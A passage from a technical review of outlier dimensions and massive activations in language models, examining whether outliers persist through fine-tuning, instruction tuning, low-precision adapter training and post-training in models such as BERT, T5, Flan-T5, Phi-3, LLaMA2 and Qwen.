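This fits the authors' argument that models adapt existing outliers to store task knowledge, not that the outliers held it from the start. The values of GPT-2's outliers also vary more between sentences after fine-tuning, which makes them better suited to carrying a label than to the constant push towards common words that Macocco and colleagues found in several newer models.

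The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the value of a single outlier "drives downstream model decisions". The threshold test can't establish this because it is a simple form of probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property from a model's internal vectors. A review of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), notes that a vector can contain information that later computation never uses. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3 14B. The researchers could often read a word's broader category from the model's vectors, but changing the vectors along the directions they had found only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

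Replacing GPT-2's principal outlier with its average value would show whether the classifier depends on it or can get the same information from the other dimensions. Rudman and colleagues did not run this test. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's outliers in their ablations, but in every layer, so their results don't answer this question.

### Choosing the best of many dimensions

The team picked the principal outlier by its variance on training sentences and tested it on other sentences, so the choice didn't bias its results. The paper doesn't say whether they chose the best of all dimensions by its training accuracy or its validation accuracy. If they used the validation sentences both to choose that dimension and to score it, chance inflates its score somewhat.

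Luck can raise the best dimension's score more when the validation set is small. With RTE's 277 examples, the accuracy of a useless dimension has a standard error of 3 points. The highest of 768 independent draws is typically a little over 3 standard errors above the average, so the best of 768 useless dimensions would score about 60%. Real dimensions are correlated, which lowers this figure. BERT's best dimension scored 61.73% on RTE, and the full model scored 61.01%. On QNLI, with 5,463 examples, choosing the best of 768 equally good dimensions that are about 90% accurate would add at most about 1.3 points, which is too little to explain the 20-point gap between BERT's fifth-largest outlier and its largest.

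The published numbers don't show how the team chose the best dimension. In six of the 40 combinations of model and task, the reported maximum over all dimensions is lower than the score for the principal outlier alone. For GPT-2 on SST-2, for example, the maximum is 91.43%, but the principal outlier scores 91.69%. The maximum could not be lower if the team had taken the highest validation score in each run and used the same thresholds and sentences in both experiments. They may have used training data to choose the dimension, or rerun the search with a new sample.

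Rudman and colleagues also report seven cases in which the best dimension beat the full model. Five are on RTE, and the other two are Pythia-410M on QNLI and QQP. For the three largest improvements, which include RoBERTa's on RTE, the scores are all multiples of 1/128. If each score comes from 128 predictions, the best dimension got only 3, 4 and 5 more right than the full model.

Fukuhata and Kano show how a few dimensions can outscore the full model. They chose sets of dimensions from fine-tuned BERT on one part of the data and tested them on another. On RTE, the best pair scored 70.4% on the data used to choose it, compared with 65.7% for the full model. On new data, the pair scored 65.3% and the full model 67.5%. On QNLI, a larger dataset, the best pair fell only from 88.5% to 87.9%, close to the full model's 88.7%.

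The same study suggests that label information is not confined to a few outliers. Fukuhata and Kano drew 75 random sets of three dimensions, and the best scored 94.3% on new SST-2 sentences, compared with 94.8% for all 768 dimensions. The fifth-best set scored 92.9%. If each of these five sets did well because of one special dimension, BERT would need about 17 such dimensions for 75 draws to produce five successes on average. The study doesn't report the variances of the dimensions in these sets, so some or all of those dimensions could be outliers.

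Much larger models show similar redundancy. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied models that turn a text and a task description into one vector. They trained a simple classifier on only the first two of the 3,584 dimensions produced by the 7.6-billion-parameter gte-Qwen2. It scored 76.34 on average across five classification tasks, slightly more than a classifier given all 1,024 dimensions of the older E5-large. They chose the dimensions by position rather than variance, and randomly chosen dimensions gave similar results. A fine-tuned model can evidently spread label information over many dimensions, so accurate classification from one outlier dimension doesn't mean that the outlier has a special role.

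### Outliers in the weight updates

Rudman and colleagues cite *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* as further evidence that models store task information in a few dimensions. In that paper, however, Zhang, Liu and Shao treat all 7,087,872 parameters of a BERT layer as one long list, and each dimension is a single parameter in that list rather than a position in the hidden vector. Their outliers are the parameters that fine-tuning changes unusually strongly.

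They first fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa normally and saved the parameters after every pass through the data. From these checkpoints they calculated the main directions in which each layer's parameters had moved. They then went back to the pre-trained model and let each layer move only along those directions:

new parameters = original parameters + V·θ

The columns of V are the fixed directions, and θ is a list of adjustable numbers, 32 per layer for most tasks. The embeddings and the final classifier could still change freely. BERT averaged 81.21 across eight GLUE tasks, compared with 82.13 after normal fine-tuning and 72.54 when the 32 directions were random. This shows that a good solution lies close to the original model along a few directions. However, the team extracted those directions from a full fine-tuning run on the same task, so the result doesn't show that 32 numbers are enough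 to find them.

The directions transfer only partly to other tasks. When the team built a shared set of directions from one checkpoint for each of the eight tasks, BERT averaged 82.48. When they left out the checkpoint for the task being tested, the average fell to 76.47, still above the 70.82 for random directions. The solutions for different tasks within the shared set also had low cosine similarity. This seems to conflict with Rudman and colleagues' conclusion that different tasks use highly similar subspaces, although similar activations could in principle come from different weight changes.

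To test the outliers, Zhang and his co-authors set about 0.3% of each layer's parameters to zero, choosing those with the most extreme updates. BERT's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.95% to 50.92%, which is what a model scores by always giving the same answer. When they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen parameters instead, accuracy was 91.79%. They infer that the outliers are crucial for bringing task knowledge into the model.

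The comparison is less even than it looks because many of the outliers are LayerNorm gains. The team lists the ten strongest outliers in each of BERT's 12 layers, and 37 of these 120 are gains. A layer has only 1,536 gains, about 0.02% of its parameters, so a random 0.3% of the layer would include about five. Zeroing a gain removes all variation in one dimension of the vector, while zeroing an ordinary weight removes one small connection. The collapse may therefore reflect damage to normalisation as much as the loss of anything specific to the task. Repeating the test with the gains left intact would distinguish these explanations.

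## Instruction tuning from T5 to Flan-T5

Instruction tuning is much broader than training a two-way classifier, because it teaches the model to respond in words to many kinds of request. In *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared outlier dimensions in Google's T5 models with those in Flan-T5, a family of similarly sized models that Google trained to follow instructions. Muting four outlier dimensions lowered the largest T5's average score by 14.7 points, but the largest Flan-T5's by only 1.4.

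If the outliers had kept their positions while the model came to depend on them less, that would show that outliers can survive fine-tuning even as their role shrinks. The study can't establish this, because Flan-T5 was not fine-tuned from the T5 models in the comparison. The scores are also hard to compare.

### How the team found and muted outliers

T5 has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer one token at a time using the encoder's output. Like Llama, T5 uses RMSNorm, with gains that scale only the copy of the hidden vector that enters the next computation.

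Zhao and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier in a layer if its gain lies more than 3 standard deviations from the layer's mean. They took this rule from Puccetti and colleagues but dropped the requirement that disabling the dimension do unusual damage, so their lists don't depend on what a dimension does. They then count the layers in which each dimension qualifies. In the decoder of Flan-T5-XXL, the largest model, dimension 550 qualifies in 23 of 24 layers. Outliers recur much less in the encoder of T5-11B, where the most frequent one, dimension 869, qualifies in 13 layers and the next most frequent in only 5.

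Dimension 550 never qualifies as an outlier in the encoder of the same model, and the team found that the two stacks generally have different outliers. They suggest the residual connections may be the reason. Each stack keeps its own running sum, and the decoder reads the encoder's output through matrices that mix all the dimensions, so nothing forces the positions to match. Some outliers do overlap, though. In T5-Small, 6 of the 17 encoder outliers are also decoder outliers, compared with about one expected by chance. In Flan-T5-Small, dimension 511 qualifies in 7 of 8 layers in both stacks. The stacks share a table of token embeddings, which may explain some of this overlap.

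The team muted a dimension by setting its gain to zero in every layer of the encoder or decoder. They chose the dimensions that qualified as outliers in the most layers, separately for the encoder and the decoder, so "four dimensions" means four in each. In T5-11B this changes 4 × 48 = 192 of 11 billion parameters, which is one gain per layer for each dimension. But a T5 encoder layer normalises its input twice and a decoder layer three times. If 192 is exact, the other gains in each layer were left unchanged, and the computations that follow them could still use the dimension.

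Muting also leaves the value in the residual stream, whereas Kovaleva and colleagues removed it from BERT's hidden vector. The value still counts towards the root mean square, so the test can't detect the scaling role that Qiu and colleagues proposed. The test may also miss the dimensions with the largest activations, which reach about 150,000 in T5-11B, because such dimensions can have very small gains, as Qiu and colleagues found.

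### Whether the positions match

Zhao and colleagues list the outlier positions only for the smallest and largest model in each family. T5-11B has 1,024 dimensions and Flan-T5-XXL has 4,096, so dimension 550 of one doesn't correspond to dimension 550 of the other. That leaves the two Small models, which both have 512 dimensions. Counting every dimension that qualifies in at least one layer gives these overlaps:

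| Stack | T5-Small outliers | Flan-T5-Small outliers | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 17 | 11 | 1 (dimension 367) | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Decoder | 33 | 40 | 3 (268, 329 and 417) | 2.6 | 0.04 |

The overlap between the outlier dimensions of T5-Small and Flan-T5-Small is close to chance. The strongest outliers of T5-Small, dimension 275 in the encoder and 206 in the decoder, don't qualify as outliers in the same stack of Flan-T5-Small. But Flan-T5-Small isn't a fine-tuned copy of T5-Small, because it has 8 layers in each stack instead of 6, and instruction tuning doesn't add layers. The mismatch is therefore not strong evidence against outliers persisting through fine-tuning.

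According to T5X's *Models*, Google's list of published checkpoints, Flan-T5 started from a different model, T5 1.1. Google pre-trained T5 1.1 separately, with a different feed-forward computation and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It then trained the model for another 100,000 steps to continue text before training it on instructions. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) also name this adapted model as their starting point in *The Flan Collection*. The lists therefore come from separate pre-training runs, and separate runs had no outliers in common in the Pythia experiment either. Comparing the lists doesn't show whether instruction tuning moved any outliers.

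The distillation experiments of Zhao and colleagues include a model with a known parent, BERT-base fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each dimension of its last layer varied across tokens. The two most variable were dimensions 308 and 381, the same two that Kovaleva and colleagues had identified before fine-tuning. Dimension 308 had a standard deviation of 5.04, compared with a typical value of about 0.58. Dimension 381 had 0.96, only slightly more than dimensions 251 and 539.

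Only dimension 308 would pass the variance test of Rudman and colleagues, which sets the threshold at five times the average variance. The published figures imply an average standard deviation of about 0.60, so the average variance is at least 0.36 and the threshold at least 1.8. Dimension 381 has a variance of only 0.92. BERT's outliers kept their positions at the top of the ranking, but whether both survived depends on how an outlier is defined.

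### What happened when the team muted them

The team tested every model on MNLI, QNLI, RTE and SST-2 without giving it any worked examples. The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" dimensions are randomly chosen non-outliers.

| Size (T5 / Flan-T5) | T5, full | T5, 4 ordinary muted | T5, 4 outliers muted | Flan-T5, full | Flan-T5, 4 ordinary muted | Flan-T5, 4 outliers muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
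| Small | 53.47 | 54.45 | 50.65 | 66.00 | 65.20 | 58.87 |
| Base | 56.45 | 56.69 | 55.30 | 81.37 | 80.48 | 78.73 |
| Large | 60.48 | 60.70 | 59.55 | 86.05 | 86.24 | 85.89 |
| 3B / XL | 65.51 | 65.19 | 61.20 | 87.00 | 87.14 | 84.07 |
| 11B / XXL | 66.32 | 65.50 | 51.63 | 88.29 | 88.33 | 86.90 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger T5 models depend heavily on a few outliers, whereas larger Flan-T5 models are less sensitive to them than smaller ones. Neither trend is steady. From the smallest Flan-T5 model to the largest, the losses are 7.13, 2.64, 0.16, 2.93 and 1.39 points. The 0.16-point loss in Flan-T5-Large is too small to distinguish from noise, since the average has a standard error of roughly half a point.

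Within the T5 family, activation size also doesn't predict how much muting outliers hurts performance. T5-Large, 3B and 11B have the same number of layers and dimensions, and their largest activations shrink as the parameter count grows. Yet muting four outliers lowers performance by 0.93 points in T5-Large, 4.31 in 3B and 14.69 in 11B. The team measured activations on a single passage and selected the muted dimensions by gain, so the largest activations may not be in the muted dimensions.

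They also muted larger groups in Flan-T5:

| Flan-T5 | 20 outliers muted | 100 ordinary muted | 100 outliers muted | Largest ordinary group muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 49.73 | 60.33 | Too few outliers | 47.61 (256 dimensions) |
| Base | 54.77 | 72.10 | Too few outliers | 49.90 (384) |
| Large | 83.94 | 84.12 | 49.55 | 49.68 (512) |
| XL | 83.27 | 86.98 | 50.23 | 80.97 (512) |
| XXL | 86.90 | 87.72 | 83.37 | 87.65 (512) |

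Muting 512 ordinary dimensions lowers Flan-T5-XXL's score by only 0.64 points, but that is only an eighth of its dimensions, compared with half of Flan-T5-Large's. Comparing outliers with ordinary dimensions is more informative. In Flan-T5-XL, muting 100 outliers lowers the score by 36.8 points, while muting 100 ordinary dimensions lowers it by 0.02. Muting only the four most recurrent outliers has little effect, perhaps because other outliers can compensate, much as either of BERT's outliers can partly compensate for the other.

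Flan-T5-XXL, by contrast, loses only 4.92 points when the team mutes 100 outliers. Those 100 are 2.4% of its dimensions, compared with 4.9% in XL and 9.8% in Large, so the model could depend on a larger group of dimensions.

### Whether dependence really fell

Flan-T5 scores higher than T5 before any outliers are muted, so the losses from muting four outliers are easier to compare as shares of each full model's lead over random guessing. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) gives random-guessing accuracy as 33.3% on MNLI and 50% on the other three tasks, which averages 45.8%.

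| Size (T5 / Flan-T5) | Points lost, T5 | Points lost, Flan-T5 | Share of lead lost, T5 | Share of lead lost, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.82 | 7.13 | 37% | 35% |
| Base | 1.15 | 2.64 | 11% | 7% |
| Large | 0.93 | 0.16 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 3B / XL | 4.31 | 2.93 | 22% | 7% |
| 11B / XXL | 14.69 | 1.39 | 72% | 3% |

Measured in points, Flan-T5 loses more than T5 at the two smallest sizes and less at the other three. Proportionally, it loses less at every size, although the Small models hardly differ. The two smallest Flan-T5 models therefore look less dependent than their T5 counterparts only on the proportional measure, but the largest loses much less on both.

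T5-Large scores 50.6% on QNLI and 50.2% on SST-2, which is close to guessing, so muting its outliers can't reduce its accuracy much further. T5-Base gets 57.3% on SST-2 in this test, but the same team's fine-tuned copy reaches 94.7%, so low scores here don't show that T5 is incapable of the tasks. T5-Small's accuracy on SST-2 rises from 71.0% to 79.6% when the team mutes four ordinary dimensions. A model that responds poorly to the prompt may give one answer too often, and a small disturbance can shift that tendency in either direction.

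This doesn't account for T5-11B's loss of between 9 and 19 points on each task, and neither does the difference in width. Four dimensions are 0.4% of T5-11B but only 0.1% of Flan-T5-XXL, where the same share would be 16 dimensions. Flan-T5-XXL still loses only 1.39 points with 20 outliers muted.

Training on the test tasks could explain more of the gap. Flan-T5's training collection includes an earlier collection by Wei and colleagues that covers all four tasks, and Longpre and colleagues list RTE among the tasks they trained on. The original T5 was also trained on GLUE during pre-training, according to T5X, but Flan-T5 was trained on the tasks in many different wordings, which could make its answers more robust to damage of any kind. Damage that lowers the score on a harder task can also leave the score on an easy, familiar one unchanged. With four outliers muted, Flan-T5-XXL still scores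 95.87% on SST-2, the same as before, but falls from 74.62% to 69.94% on MNLI. The MNLI drop accounts for 1.17 of the 1.39 points lost on average.

The amount of instruction tuning also varied with model size. If the step numbers in Google's checkpoint names continue from the parent model's, Flan-T5-Small had 98,000 steps of instruction tuning, while XL had 38,000 and XXL had 14,000. The model with the most tuning lost the largest share of its lead, the opposite of what one would expect if instruction tuning steadily reduced dependence on outliers. But small models may depend more on any four dimensions, and the data can't separate the effect of model size from that of tuning.

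A proper test would compare each Flan-T5 model with the text-continuation version of T5 1.1 that it started from. Google has published both for all five sizes, and they have the same shape, so researchers could compare their gains without running any text through them. Dependence would be harder to measure. T5 1.1 needs fine-tuning before it can perform tasks, according to Hugging Face's *t5 v1 1 xxl* model card, and its text-continuation version may also score too close to chance on these four tasks for muting to lower its scores much. Researchers could instead mute the same dimensions in both models and measure how much worse each becomes at predicting ordinary text. They would also need to remove the values from the residual stream, because zeroing the gains leaves any scaling effect intact.

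## Adapter fine-tuning in which positions hold and magnitudes drift

Rudman and colleagues measured their models before and after fine-tuning but not in between. Engineers who fine-tune in low precision need to know what happens at every step, because a setting chosen at the start stops working if the outliers move. For *Quaff*, Huang and Wu tracked outlier channels during training and found that more than 90% of those they detected were on a list drawn up beforehand. The channels' magnitudes were much less stable. In one type of layer, the channels that were largest at the start tended to rank lower among the large channels after 1,000 steps.

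### Why one large channel matters in 8-bit arithmetic

An 8-bit format stores each value as a whole number from −127 to 127, along with a step size that many values share. The usual rule makes the step just big enough for the largest value:

step = largest absolute value / 127

Suppose four channels have the values 0.2, −0.5, 0.6 and 60. The quantization step is 60 / 127 ≈ 0.47, so the three small values round to 0, −0.47 and 0.47.

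| Original value | Stored as | Read back as | Stored as, after scaling | Read back as, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.19 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.47 | −11 | −0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.47 | 13 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 127 | 60 | 127 | 60 |

The last two columns show a common remedy. Before rounding, one divides the large channel by a factor s and multiplies the weights that read from it by s, which leaves the result of the matrix multiplication unchanged. Huang and Wu calculate the factor as

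s = √(largest value in the channel / largest weight reading from it)

and never let it fall below 1. If the largest weight is 0.6, s is √(60 / 0.6) = 10. The outlier shrinks to 6 and the step to 0.047.

If fine-tuning then raises the outlier to 240 and the factor stays at 10, the step grows to 0.19. Updating the factor to 20 would have kept the step at 0.094. If an outlier of 60 instead appears in a channel without a factor, the step returns to 0.47. In this example, an outdated position increases the step more than an outdated size does.

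Recomputing every factor at every step would solve both problems, but it requires keeping all the weights in full precision. Quaff recomputes factors only for a fixed list of channels, O, and leaves the rest at 1. It splits the multiplication in two:

output = X̂·W + X̂_O·(s_O − 1)·W_O

X̂ is the scaled input. The first term uses 8-bit weights that never change, and the second needs full-precision weights only for the listed channels. Each new factor is 20% of the previous one plus 80% of the value calculated from the current batch. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Phi-3 trained 1.73 times as fast as in 32-bit precision and used 30% less memory.

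All this depends on the outliers staying on the list. Huang and Wu assume that "certain activation outlier channels retain stable spatial positions" during fine-tuning, and call this the outlier spatial stability hypothesis. As worded, it would be true if only two or three channels were stable. Their hit rates are a test of the stronger claim that nearly all outliers stay where they were.

### What adapters can and cannot change

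Most of Huang and Wu's experiments use low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

new weights = W + (α/r)·B·A

Huang and Wu set both the rank r and the constant α to 16. For a matrix W with 3,072 rows and columns, A and B together have about 98,000 numbers, compared with 9.4 million in W. B normally starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Training so few parameters can still improve a model's performance. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) raised OLMo-1B's accuracy on school science questions from 61% to 67% by training adapters with 0.16% as many parameters as the model.

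The combined weights could change a lot even though W is frozen. Huang and Wu used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0002, so an entry of A or B could move by about 0.2 in 1,000 steps if every step went the same way. Each entry of B·A is a sum of 16 products, so it could reach about 16 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. Ordinary fine-tuning at the learning rate Rudman and colleagues used for GPT-2 could move a weight by only 0.01 in the same number of steps. Real updates are far smaller than either limit, but adapters could in principle create or remove outliers.

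The normalisation gains, however, stay fixed. The example in Huang and Wu's published code attaches adapters to every linear layer, and the gains are not part of any linear layer. Raman and colleagues found that normalisation adds outlier channels in the step that multiplies by the gains, so some of the stability in the inputs to the attention and feed-forward layers comes from the fine-tuning method itself, which keeps the gains fixed.

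### Hit rates by type of layer

Huang and Wu identified outlier channels using 512 examples from OIG/Chip2, a collection of instructions and responses. Their paper misprints the rule for what counts as an outlier, but a saved list in their code has "mean_times100.0" in its file name, which suggests that the rule was meant to include any channel whose largest value exceeds 100 times the mean. The Phi-3 model in that code had already been trained to follow instructions, so its results concern further tuning, not the first fine-tuning after pre-training.

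The budget for the list depends on which matrix the channels feed into. The query, key and value matrices take the normalised hidden vector as input, as do the up- and gate-projections, which expand it for the feed-forward computation. The attention output matrix takes the combined results of the attention heads. The down-projection takes the expanded feed-forward vector and shrinks it back to the length of the hidden vector. The table shows the standard budgets, their equivalents in Phi-3, and the hit rates from a run with contexts of 32,000 tokens.

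| Matrix reading the input | List budget | Channels listed in Phi-3 | Hit rate | Expected from a random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 0.03% | about 1 of 3,072 | 100% | 0.03% |
| Up- and gate-projection | 0.03% | about 1 of 3,072 | 100% | 0.03% |
| Attention output | 4% | about 123 of 3,072 | 98.3% | 4% |
| Down-projection | 10% | about 819 of 8,192 | 91.1% | 10% |

That run trained Phi-3 on LongForm, a set of long-form writing tasks, using the list from OIG/Chip2. Hit rates also stayed above 90% when Huang and Wu used the same list while training on GPQA, so the list is not specific to the data that produced it. LLaMA2-7B reached similar rates on OIG/Chip2. Huang and Wu also trained a third model, OPT-1.3B, but report no hit rates for it. OPT-1.3B might have been a harder test, because An and colleagues found that outliers are more dispersed in the larger OPT-6.7B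 than in LLaMA2-13B or Mistral 7B.

All four rates are far above chance, but only the first two rows concern the dimensions of the hidden vector. The attention output and down-projection matrices take other vectors as input, whose dimensions are numbered separately, so their hit rates don't show whether the dimensions that Rudman and colleagues studied persist. In the first two rows, the list holds only about one channel, and a rate of 100% means that whenever a channel qualified, it was the listed one. This is good evidence that the strongest outlier in each layer stayed in place, but it gives no information about weaker ones.

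When every layer had the same budget, hit rates fell below 50% in the volatile layers (the attention output and the down-projection). This could have happened even if the outliers stayed in place, because the hit rate can't exceed the length of the list divided by the number of outliers detected. If the same 900 channels of Phi-3's down-projection qualified as outliers at every step, a list of 5% of the channels, or 410, could catch at most 46% of the outliers.

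There is also no control measurement on a model that isn't being trained. Dong and colleagues found in *HiFA4* that outlier lists for attention keys differ between prompts even when the model stays the same, so differences in text might account for some or all of the misses in the down-projection.

A short list of channels provides most of the practical benefit. On GPQA, LLaMA2-7B scored 58.7 with no listed channels, 61.2 with an overall budget of 1% and 62.6 with 5%. Phi-3 scored 70.7, 73.6 and 74.0 in the same three settings. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, a 5% budget improved each model's score by less than a point over no list.

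### How the sizes drift

To measure changes in size, Huang and Wu correlated LLaMA2-7B's scaling factors before training with those at later steps, using the top 1% of channels. In the down-projection, the correlation fell to about −0.35 after 1,000 steps. Among these channels, those that had the largest factors before training therefore tended to have smaller factors than the others by that point.

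Such a result can occur with a high hit rate. Suppose three listed channels have factors of 12, 10 and 8 before training, and 8, 10 and 11 afterwards. All three are still outliers, so the hit rate is 100%, but the correlation is −0.98. If every factor had doubled instead, the correlation would be 1. The correlation therefore reflects changes in the outliers' relative sizes but not a uniform rise or fall.

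Huang and Wu also don't explain how they chose the top 1% of channels, which could affect the correlation. If they included channels that ranked in the top 1% either before training or at the later step, the selection itself would lower the correlation, because a channel with a small factor at the start could only be included if it had a large one later. The current factors are also noisy, since they come from batches of 16 examples. But constant noise would lower the correlation from the first step and would not explain why it kept falling.

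Keeping the factors fixed hurt performance only slightly in a 24-hour run on a laptop, less than expected if they had become this outdated. Phi-3 reached a perplexity of 2.970 with fixed factors, 2.962 with Quaff and 2.995 without scaling. The drift may have done more harm in LLaMA2-7B, the model in which Huang and Wu measured the correlation, where Quaff scored 2.0 points higher on GPQA than methods of similar efficiency.

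The down-projection is probably the most volatile layer because its input is a product. In these models, each channel of the expanded vector is the gate's output multiplied by the up-projection's output, so a 20% rise in both raises the channel by 44%. According to *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025), the inputs to down-projections are also almost the only place where massive, token-specific outliers appear, while channel-wise outliers occur mainly in the inputs to the attention, up- and gate-projections. If a channel spikes at only a few tokens, its maximum depends heavily on which text the batch contains.

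Some large values fall outside any short list of channels. In *Accurate INT8 Training Through Dynamic Block-Level Fallback*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) set aside the 5% of channels and 5% of tokens with the largest total magnitudes, then looked for extreme values in the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a value of 151 there, compared with a maximum of 124 in the outlier channels. In GPT2-XL, which has no gate, the largest remaining value was 30, compared with 58 in the outlier channels. Their method therefore checks small blocks of values during training and gives higher precision to those with outliers. Quaff ranks channels by how often they spike, not by total magnitude, so its lists would catch some of the values that fell outside the top 5%.

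The number of outliers may change as well. Huang and Wu write that activations shift during fine-tuning, often until nearly all channels exceed the fixed threshold of *LLM.int8()*. By that definition, a list of 5% of the channels would then have a hit rate close to 5%, even if every original outlier had stayed in place. Their memory figures fit poorly with such extreme growth, because *LLM.int8()* needed 16.4 GB on four instruction data sets, much closer to the 14.6 GB of plain 8-bit training than to the 24.1 GB of full precision.

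### An untested explanation

Huang and Wu attribute the stability to outlier channels acting as anchors for "high-level semantic primitives" that connect a model's general knowledge with its new task. They didn't test this by disabling the channels or by checking whether the channels' values vary with meaning. They also cite the consistent role of tokens such as BERT's start marker, but they measured their hit rates in Phi-3 and LLaMA2, which were never trained to summarise a text at such a marker.

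However, the outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B could keep their positions without encoding anything about the task. An and colleagues found that the most extreme inputs to the model's down-projections occur at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. They traced those in the second layer to unusually large weights in the up- and gate-projections, which LoRA leaves frozen. Their threshold of 1,000 times the mean was stricter than Quaff's, though, so the weaker outliers on Quaff's lists could behave differently.

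### When every weight can change

Huang and Wu did not test their hypothesis with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. The closest later evidence on stable positions comes from pre-training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026; not the *HiFA4* team) tracked outliers while training models in 4-bit arithmetic. Between about steps 400 and 5,400, the large values moved from channel to channel. By step 15,000 they had settled in a small, fixed set of channels. As training continued, the largest magnitudes fell or levelled off, and the gap between the first and third largest narrowed.

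So outlier positions can hold steady while sizes change, even when no weight is frozen. Fine-tuning usually begins long after this settling period and uses a lower learning rate, which makes stable positions more likely. But pre-training data stay broadly the same throughout, and a new task might disturb channels that continued pre-training would not.

Subramanian and colleagues give a reason why full fine-tuning might also leave the outliers unchanged. They studied "super weights", single parameters, mostly in the down-projections, that produce activation spikes. Setting these to zero in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity 3,663-fold. When they trained only the 100 largest weights, accuracy on the science questions dropped from 60.65% to 25.30%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections, accuracy rose to 64.18%.

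The run with 100 weights lasted about 420 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so each weight could move by only about 0.04. If a model tolerates so little change in these weights, successful fine-tuning probably must keep them close to their original values, and the spikes they produce would stay in the same channels whatever the task. This is an inference from training the weights in isolation, and in full fine-tuning other weights could adjust to compensate.

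A direct test would be to fine-tune one model twice on the same data, once with adapters and once with all weights trainable, and compare both hit rates with that of an unchanged copy. The nearest substitute is Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations in the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral stayed largely where they had been before fine-tuning.

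## Released base models and their post-trained versions

Several companies publish a base model alongside the assistant they trained from it. Comparing the two models tests whether outliers persist through real post-training, which usually changes all the weights and lasts much longer than the GLUE and adapter runs. Chen and colleagues compared the largest activation in three such pairs of Qwen2.5 models and found almost no change in two of the pairs. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a few components and found the same components in the base and post-trained versions of three models. They also showed that models perform far worse without those components, which can't be learned from comparing activation sizes.

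### Peak activations in Qwen2.5

Chen and his co-authors ran every model on the same 5,000 passages, about 19.5 million tokens. The passages included mathematics, code, web pages, reference works and text in Chinese and other languages. Most were about 4,000 tokens long. They recorded six kinds of values, including the hidden vector after each layer and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward computations, and reported the maximum across all six.

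| Qwen2.5 size | Base | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7,968 | 7,968 | none |
| 7B | 13,248 | 13,312 | +0.5% |
| 32B | 30,848 | 22,144 | −28% |

The rise in the 7B model may be the smallest the team could have detected, because all these values are consistent with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 64 between 8,192 and 16,384. The team ran both models in each pair on the same text, so differences in the text can't explain the fall in the 32B model.

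That fall doesn't mean that the model's main massive activations shrank. Chen and his co-authors found that instruction tuning hardly changed the peaks in the middle layers but reduced those in the late layers. For the 32B base model, they also list a peak of 22,144 at one layer that meets their test for massive activations, and this is exactly the maximum of the Instruct version. Most likely, the base model had an even larger value in a late layer, which instruction tuning reduced to below 22,144. The two maxima would then come from different layers, and possibly from different dimensions, even though the middle-layer outliers had stayed the same.

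In the two smaller models, the maximum probably comes from the same dimension before and after post-training, because a different dimension would be unlikely to peak at almost exactly the same value. But the team doesn't report which dimension holds the maximum, and warns against using the maximum as a test for fixed outlier dimensions.

A comparison may also miss some changes because of the text it uses. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version. Their activations were similar on web text but differed in the later layers on prompts that gave instructions. The Qwen2.5 comparison used mostly ordinary documents, so the late layers may change more in actual use than it found.

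Differences between model families are far larger than the effect of instruction tuning. Qwen3.5-9B has a maximum of 956, while Qwen3-8B reaches at least 17,664. Continued pre-training also changes the maximum. In Ling-mini, it rose 34%, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion, although the training task stayed the same.

Architecture seems to matter too. Qwen3-32B peaks at 35,328, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly as many parameters, peaks at only 1,512. Su and his co-authors worked out how mixture-of-experts models produce their massive activations.

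### How a few experts write massive activations

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, 6,144 in all, and runs eight per token in each layer. The layer then adds this sum to the residual stream:

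g₁·E₁(x) + g₂·E₂(x) + … + g₈·E₈(x)

Here x is the normalised hidden vector, E₁ to E₈ are the selected experts, and g₁ to g₈ are the router's weights for them.

Su and colleagues recorded the largest absolute value that each expert's down-projection produced on a sample of web text. They call an expert a super expert if it meets three conditions:

- Its largest value is above the 99.5th percentile for all experts.
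- Its largest value is more than a tenth of the highest value in the model.
- It is in a layer where massive activations form.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three highest values are 744, 540 and 430, and the fourth is 63.5. This gap is so wide that the team found the same three experts when they varied the thresholds. The list is less clear-cut for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, whose tenth-highest value is 67.0, just above the threshold of 61.6.

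Massive activations build up over three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, counting layers from 0:

1. In layer 1, the router gives expert 68 a very high score for the first token.
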